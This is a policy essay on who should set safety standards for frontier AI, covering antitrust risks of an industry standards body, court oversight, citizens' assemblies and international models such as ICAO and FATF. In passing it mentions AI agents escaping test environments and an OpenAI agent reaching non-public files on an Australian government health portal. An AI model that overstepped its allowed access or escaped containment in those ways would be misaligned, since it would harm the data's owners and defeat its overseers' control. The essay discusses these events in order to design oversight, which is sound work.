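Private control also has critics, including some competitors. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. He wants the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Cohere would gain if its larger rivals lost influence over the rules, but industries have abused safety standards before.

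In 1980 the association that publishes the National Electrical Code was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, who said that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law, even though they had followed the association's voting rules. A company could similarly fill a SAFA working group with people who would vote for a test that only its own models could pass cheaply.

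Gomez was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown in AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

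American antitrust law already permits a good deal of cooperation. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about flaws, incidents and defences, but says that agreements on release dates or the pace of development carry more legal risk. Three laboratories could probably tell each other how an agent got out of its test environment. If they agreed to use the same test for escapes, a court might weigh the benefits against any harm to competitors. An agreement not to release new models before March would be the riskiest, because it would directly limit what customers could buy.

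Such an agreement might be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to let agencies trade off competition against safety. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance.

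Companies have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reported in July 2026 that the government had not replaced them. In September the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would sue. But as Mondaq explains, guidance only describes how federal agencies intend to use their own powers, so a competitor could still sue.

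A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations may have to pay, but it does not protect the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. SAFA would have trouble showing a balance of interests if its three founders controlled the votes.

### The laboratories' reply

In September 2026, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued against relying on self-regulation. Supporters of an industry body reply mainly that legislation is too slow and that the laboratories have most of the knowledge.

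The first argument has some merit. California's definition of an incident was out of date within months of taking effect, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. But industry bodies can be slow too. SAFA had apparently not launched almost five months after Hassabis's essay.

The knowledge argument justifies giving laboratories a large part in drafting but not the final vote, since an agency can consult their engineers without letting the laboratories decide. The argument also depends on the companies sharing what they know. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit the access they give outside evaluators and can stop using those evaluators. A law requiring access would let the public benefit from the laboratories' knowledge without relying on their goodwill.

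### Choosing the mildest body

Banking shows what can happen when companies choose their own regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being lenient. The office was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue and in 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. Countrywide had already sold itself to Bank of America to avoid collapse. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

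AI companies already choose among voluntary commitments. Meta signed the White House accord but not the EU's code of practice. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, backed the Paris call, a declaration in which the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody had made clear how signatories would enforce the promises. Google is helping to plan SAFA, so it can help write one set of rules without accepting another.

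The opposite problem arises when several bodies could act and none has to. Under the accord, each company has an internal team and an external auditor, while CAISSI tests some of the same models. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays in such a system. If all three missed a fault that let an agent escape, each could reasonably say it had expected another to check for it.

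*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules on privacy, product safety, competition and national security each treat AI as a different kind of thing, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. The paper still favours dividing power among many institutions. These positions are consistent if the law assigns responsibility for the gaps between institutions as well as for each institution's duties. The law could, for example, make one agency answer publicly for any serious incident that no other body's rules covered. It could also stop a company from switching verifiers after a bad result unless the new verifier saw the old report.

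### What courts require

American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to the important ones before making it binding. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious objections or gave no sensible reason for it. These duties generally don't apply to voluntary guidance or to private bodies, so SAFA could adopt a standard without showing outsiders a draft. If an agency later made that standard compulsory, it would normally have to invite comments.

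Courts can also stop officials from punishing a company unlawfully. After Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked that designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government's stated security concerns did not match its own records. Her ruling came about six months after the Pentagon acted, which is a long time when laboratories release new models every few weeks. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the case.

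*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* places a separate limit on private regulators. FINRA accused the brokerage Alpine of violating an earlier order thousands of times and began a fast procedure to expel it. Alpine argued that a private organisation was using government power without enough government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through this procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the business before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA continue its proceedings in the meantime.

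For AI, the case matters most for a body that could shut a company out of the market, as Hassabis's Standards Body eventually would. If the law made passing its tests compulsory, a developer whose model failed would have a strong argument for government review before the ban took effect. If the model was dangerous, that delay could cause harm. The safest design would let the private body report the failure and have a government official issue any emergency ban. The argument is weaker against a voluntary SAFA, because a company that leaves it can stay in business.

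European courts have approached private standards differently. In *James Elliott* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had cracked the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. The committee that writes such a standard therefore cannot insist on its own reading. If a company and a regulator disagree about a clause in EN 18286, the first AI standard, judges can settle what it means.

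If standards are law, people should be able to read them. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two nonprofits asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards organisations hold copyright in their texts and sell them. The Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests, and that the Commission had to grant access. The Court did not decide whether the copyright was valid.

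Both rulings concern finished texts, and neither requires a committee to publish its drafts, name its members' clients or give a trade union a vote. Citizens may therefore still be unable to find out who weakened a European AI standard, even though they can now find out what it requires.

### Limits on a central body

A legislature that wanted one strong body could limit what that body decides. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all mental tasks. A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether each new model was safe enough to train or use, but would have no say over how the government used the technology against rivals abroad.

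This limit would have let the board decide whether Mythos's safeguards worked but left decisions about foreign customers to elected officials. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between the two, because fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk a board accepts. A separate team would therefore estimate the risks and leave the decisions to others. If it published its estimates, outsiders could at least see when the board had accepted a risk for other reasons.

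The board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each major checkpoint. This makes reckless approvals harder, but it can also make political abuse easier. Suppose the board had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to approve a model. The president's three allies could not approve a dangerous model alone, but any two of them could block a safe one to punish its developer. To reduce this risk, blocking a model could instead require a majority vote and a written finding, with a temporary pause while the board decides.

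Written reasons are useful because somebody can compare them with the evidence, as Judge Lin did. The law could require the testing body to publish a summary of each assessment within 30 days, and require any minister or secretary who departed from the assessment to explain why. Secret details could go to a court or a congressional committee with clearance. Officials could still invent respectable reasons, but they would have to do so before they knew which records a judge might order them to produce.

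Fixed terms would have given Burns some protection if the law had also allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. But such terms may not hold. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, serve for five years, yet President Trump dismissed one in June 2025, four years before the member's term was due to end. That year the Supreme Court also let Trump remove members of several other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A body that depends on fixed terms for its independence therefore needs other protections, such as a duty to publish regardless of who is in charge.

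Citizens' assemblies would bring in people whom neither a party nor a company had chosen. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued for them in September 2026. Organizers select members of the public by lottery, usually to reflect the population's mix of ages, regions and backgrounds. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject over several weekends and make recommendations.

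An assembly could consider how much risk the public should accept in return for a more useful model, though it would be poorly suited to designing a test for AI agents. Engineers could explain what five escapes in 500 runs would mean for a hospital, and the members could say whether that was tolerable. A company would find it hard to court the members in advance because it could not know who they would be. Whoever chose the speakers and wrote the briefing papers could still steer the result, so developers and their critics should both have a say in those choices.

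Citizens' assemblies have had mixed success. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. It recommended changing the constitution, and voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. The same could happen to an AI assembly's recommendations unless the law required the standards body to answer each one in public. An assembly would also be too slow for a test that changes every quarter, but it could set the level of acceptable risk every few years, and testers could work within it.

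## One world body or several

Courts and citizens' assemblies can hold a standards body to account only within their own country, but a badly controlled agent can cause trouble in any country. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* OpenAI was still testing the agent, so Australian rules on products sold to customers could not have prevented the breach. Governments therefore also have to choose between one body and several at world level.

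### Lessons from older international bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines its title question using the history of trade, climate, labour and disarmament agreements. It defines centralisation as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues under a single global institution, and treats it as a matter of degree.

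A central body has more power over governments and other institutions. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental agreements have no such centre and have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

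Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in many. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reporting requirements, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. If several bodies dealt with AI, campaign groups could not afford to attend every meeting. If the companies could, they would often be at meetings where no campaign group was present.

However, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few countries and companies hold most of the expertise and have the most to lose.

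A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target and a public failure could discredit later attempts. The paper's example of capture is the World Health Organization, which faced accusations of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. But having many institutions gives only partial protection, because a powerful country or company can send people to every meeting of every body and smaller ones cannot.

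For AI, the hardest trade-off is probably between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. A strict AI body might lose the United States and China, while one acceptable to both might require very little. A reluctant power might accept at least some rules through narrower treaties, such as one on testing autonomous weapons.

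Cihon and colleagues think two other considerations depend on how institutions are designed. One is forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever body it expects to favour it. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade body to its intellectual property agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners tired of slow UN arms talks also changed forum, which led to the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The other is coordination between policies, which is easier with a central body but can also grow without one. Many separate trade agreements came together in the WTO, though that took decades.

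Cihon and colleagues do not choose a side. They argue that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps before anyone centralises further. They chose their cases to illustrate each consideration, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. They also concede that the WTO may owe its power more to American support than to its structure. The bodies had not merged by 2026, and Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented.

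### The case for many bodies

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) welcome the fragmentation. They argue that no single government or organisation has the capacity to govern a technology that changes this fast and has so many uses. Several bodies can try different approaches at once, and if one stalls, the others carry on. They expect the deepest cooperation among allies, with only narrow agreements between the United States and China.

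Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organisations write its technical standards, and traffic takes another route when a cable fails. They acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful material and that engineers had to add much of its security later.

The internet has many operators but very little duplication in its core standards, so it supports the case for several bodies less than it seems to. A message can take many different routes because every network uses the same basic protocol. The equivalent for AI would be many testers and enforcers working from one definition of an incident or an escape.

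The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, thought by March 2024 that the search for a single global institution had faded. The problems were too varied, the countries and companies involved too different and the politics too difficult, so many people expected several overlapping institutions, each with its own purpose, which scholars call a regime complex. This was a forecast of what governments would accept, and it did not show that the result would be safe.

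Interest in a single body has since revived. In the summer of 2026, Amodei backed a "global standards body" and Bill Gates called for a new global organisation for AI, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Such a body might start by setting a common benchmark for when a model needs extra caution. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for this, but that they share no benchmark.

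### Certifying countries instead of companies

In a middle design, a world body drafts the standards and judges the national regulators, who inspect companies. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed an International AI Organization of this kind, which GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* summarises. One of them, Robert Trager of Oxford University, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, pointing to three organisations that already set standards worldwide without inspecting companies.

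The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) dates from a conference in Chicago in 1944. The Americans wanted open competition and the British wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. As Regroup Playbook tells it, they never really settled that dispute, but the technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ("Everybody is against bad weather," joked one American delegate.)

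ICAO's council of 36 countries adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot comply with a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ, much as a NATO ally declares a reservation to a NATO standard. ICAO audits whether each country has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors. It cannot ground an airline, so penalties come from other governments. In 2015 ICAO's auditors raised serious concerns about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later did the same. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

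In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the standards, and the country where a ship is registered must enforce them. Amendments to the main safety treaty usually take effect on a fixed date unless enough countries object. The IMO also keeps a "white list" of countries that train seafarers properly, which is close to certifying a country.

Shipowners can register almost anywhere, and many choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. Officials in any port can therefore inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, even if the country that registered it has certified it. AI developers could also move to a lenient country, so governments would need a similar right to test a foreign model before anyone sold it in their territory.

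The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fights money laundering and terrorist financing, and has the strongest penalties of the three. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration rather than a treaty. Assessors, mostly from other countries, check whether a government has passed the laws the task force recommends and whether those laws work. For example, they look at whether prosecutors win cases and recover stolen money.

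A country with serious weaknesses goes on the grey list. It agrees to a plan with deadlines and leaves the list when a visiting team confirms that it has carried out the plan. The most serious cases go on the black list. Members must scrutinize business with those countries more closely, and the task force can call for stronger countermeasures. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for many years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

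Most of the punishment comes from banks, many of which stop dealing with blacklisted countries because handling the wrong customer can cost them billions in fines. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list also reduces a country's capital inflows, by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager credits this pressure for the task force's growth from 16 members to 40, with about 200 jurisdictions now committed to its standards.

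The lists work less well against powerful countries. In 2016 the task force's assessors found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force never put the country on the grey list. An AI body would need to discipline powerful countries, because the most capable models come from the United States and China.

A respected regulator can also misjudge a particular product. ICAO had issued no warning about American oversight when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on that certificate. If every country accepted CAISSI's verdict on a model because the United States had good laws, a flaw in CAISSI's test environment would affect every country's assessment of that model.

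### Trager's proposal

Trager wants a new organisation that adopts AI safety standards, certifies the countries whose laws meet them and publicly names those whose laws don't. Governments could found it with a summit declaration, as they did the FATF, and Trager thinks they could build it within months. A treaty would take far longer. The organisation would revise its standards quickly after an incident, as the FATF did in 2001, when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September attacks.

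The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might require countries to make their developers accept outside monitoring and evaluation. They might also allow AI systems to develop their successors with little human involvement only under strict oversight, and only if someone can stop the process.

Members would enforce all this through trade. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries what they need to build AI, including the Netherlands' machines for printing advanced chips, Germany's precision optics, South Korea's memory, and Japan's and Taiwan's chipmaking materials. Countries that complied would get better access to models and computing power.

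To check on companies, the organisation would use data from the firms that rent out computing power, which would report suspicious activity much as banks do. Leading developers would also share information with it directly. Trager admits that these checks fall short of nuclear arms control. Without ways to track chips and inspect sites, the organisation could not reliably detect a secret government programme.

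Checking whether a country has adopted a standard should be easy, since laws are public. In Trager's example, an official could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the US government requires companies to report AI incidents. In December 2026 that official would have found state laws in California, New York and Illinois but no general federal requirement. The organisation would then have to either accept three states' laws as enough or refuse to certify the country with the most important developers.

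A body that only read the laws would also miss their faults. California's law would pass a simple check because it requires incident reports, but its definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. An AI body would need the other half of the FATF's method, which is to assess whether the law works. It could give a regulator the records of a past incident and ask which reports the developers would have had to file.

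Voting is another difficulty. To attract the United States and China, Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though both would still have to follow the rules. If certification also required consensus, either country could block a finding against itself. The organisation could prevent this by excluding a country from decisions on its own certificate, but that might make membership less attractive to both.

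Regroup Playbook draws almost the opposite lesson from aviation. It would limit a world body to shared safety rules and leave export controls to separate deals, as the Chicago negotiators did with landing rights. That would make the body easier to join, but it would also remove the penalty that Trager's plan depends on. A compromise would be to start with certificates alone and let each country decide how to treat countries that lack one, which is roughly how ICAO works.

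### What existed by December 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI. Turkey proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, while the UK suggested global principles. Germany and Singapore both wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Regroup Playbook. More than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control.

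Accounts differ on how far support for a new institution goes. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency. According to Regroup Playbook, the Finnish and Norwegian declaration only urges countries to explore whether they need one.

The Paris call of 9 November goes further towards standards. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that they aim to publish non-sensitive results in a uniform format. That would help outsiders compare tests even if the tests remained different.

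The only governments that signed were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but their governments did not sign. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might monitor models differently, and Britain plans to promote international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the companies agreed on no shared limits for risk.

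In July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which focuses on developing countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*.

The network of government testing institutes, formed in November 2024, does more technical work than any of these through its joint tests and guides, but China is not a member.

| Body or statement | Who takes part | Does it write standards? |
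|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | Yes, voluntary ones, by consensus |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten institutes, including the American and British ones | It writes guides to testing, which standards committees can use |
| WAICO | China and 28 other countries | Too new to have a record |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies | It promises common standards |
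| Finnish and Norwegian declaration | More than 30 countries | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel's experts; all UN members in the dialogue | No; the panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion |

Only ISO and IEC have both an established process for writing standards and the participation of the two leading AI powers, but they are too slow for tests that need changing every few months. The institutes could draft tests faster and send them to the ISO committee after laboratories, including Chinese ones, had tried them. The UN's next chances to divide up the work are an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December and the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

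### Rival blocs and Chinese developers

In 2003 China planned to require every wireless device sold in the country to use its own security standard, WAPI, which foreign manufacturers could license only through Chinese companies. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American protests, and ISO's members voted WAPI down in 2006. Both sides wanted to sell the same devices everywhere, which favoured a single standard.

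That pressure is weaker for AI safety, because a chatbot still works if its developer has followed only Chinese rules, or none, whereas a laptop that cannot connect is useless. Companies that sell in both markets would pay more to meet two sets of standards, and Regroup Playbook cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that differing national standards are already expensive. But a developer that sells mainly at home has little reason to care whether standards differ abroad.

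Secrecy could make two sets of standards impossible to reconcile. An American-led body and WAICO might each require developers to hand over unreleased models for testing with secret questions. The US government would be very unlikely to let OpenAI give its newest model to a Chinese tester, and China would object to its developers giving theirs to an American one. Each bloc could instead test its own models with its own secret questions, provided both blocs wrote their questions from the same public specification and compared the two sets on an openly available model.

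Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis wants the United States to lead on standards. A body under American law could require a Chinese developer to pass its tests before selling in the United States. But it could do little about that developer's sales in China or Brazil, and it could not recall a model whose weights the developer had already published.

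LaForge and Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members jointly close their markets to any model that has not passed testing and an independent audit. The ban would apply to American and Chinese developers alike, so Beijing might accept it more readily than a rule from Washington. The countries would have to keep to the ban even when one of them wanted a model that the others had refused.

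Trade threats have less force against China than Trager's list suggests. The Netherlands already bars its main supplier from selling China the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales. A safety certificate would appeal to China only if it restored some of those exports, but Washington has restricted them for military reasons that a certificate would not remove.

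China might also join but not comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so shared AI rules would mostly restrain the United States. This is a serious objection to a scheme that checks only the text of laws, but a weaker one to a scheme that examines results. China has accepted that kind of scrutiny as a member of the FATF, which it joined in 2007, by letting foreign assessors examine its banking controls.

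Beijing also has its own reasons to control AI. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee points to a new version of China's AI safety framework and argues that a government so concerned with social stability would not tolerate AI systems that hacked state institutions. But he thinks neither China nor the U.S. will slow down first, because neither trusts the other to follow.

The United States may not need to wait for China before requiring safety tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six months of testing, their Chinese rivals would also start learning from it six months later, so the gap might barely change. Lee sees much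 less room for delay, citing an index on which the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The two figures are compatible, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. If ChinaTalk is right, Congress could require testing before release now and offer the tests to a world body once one exists.
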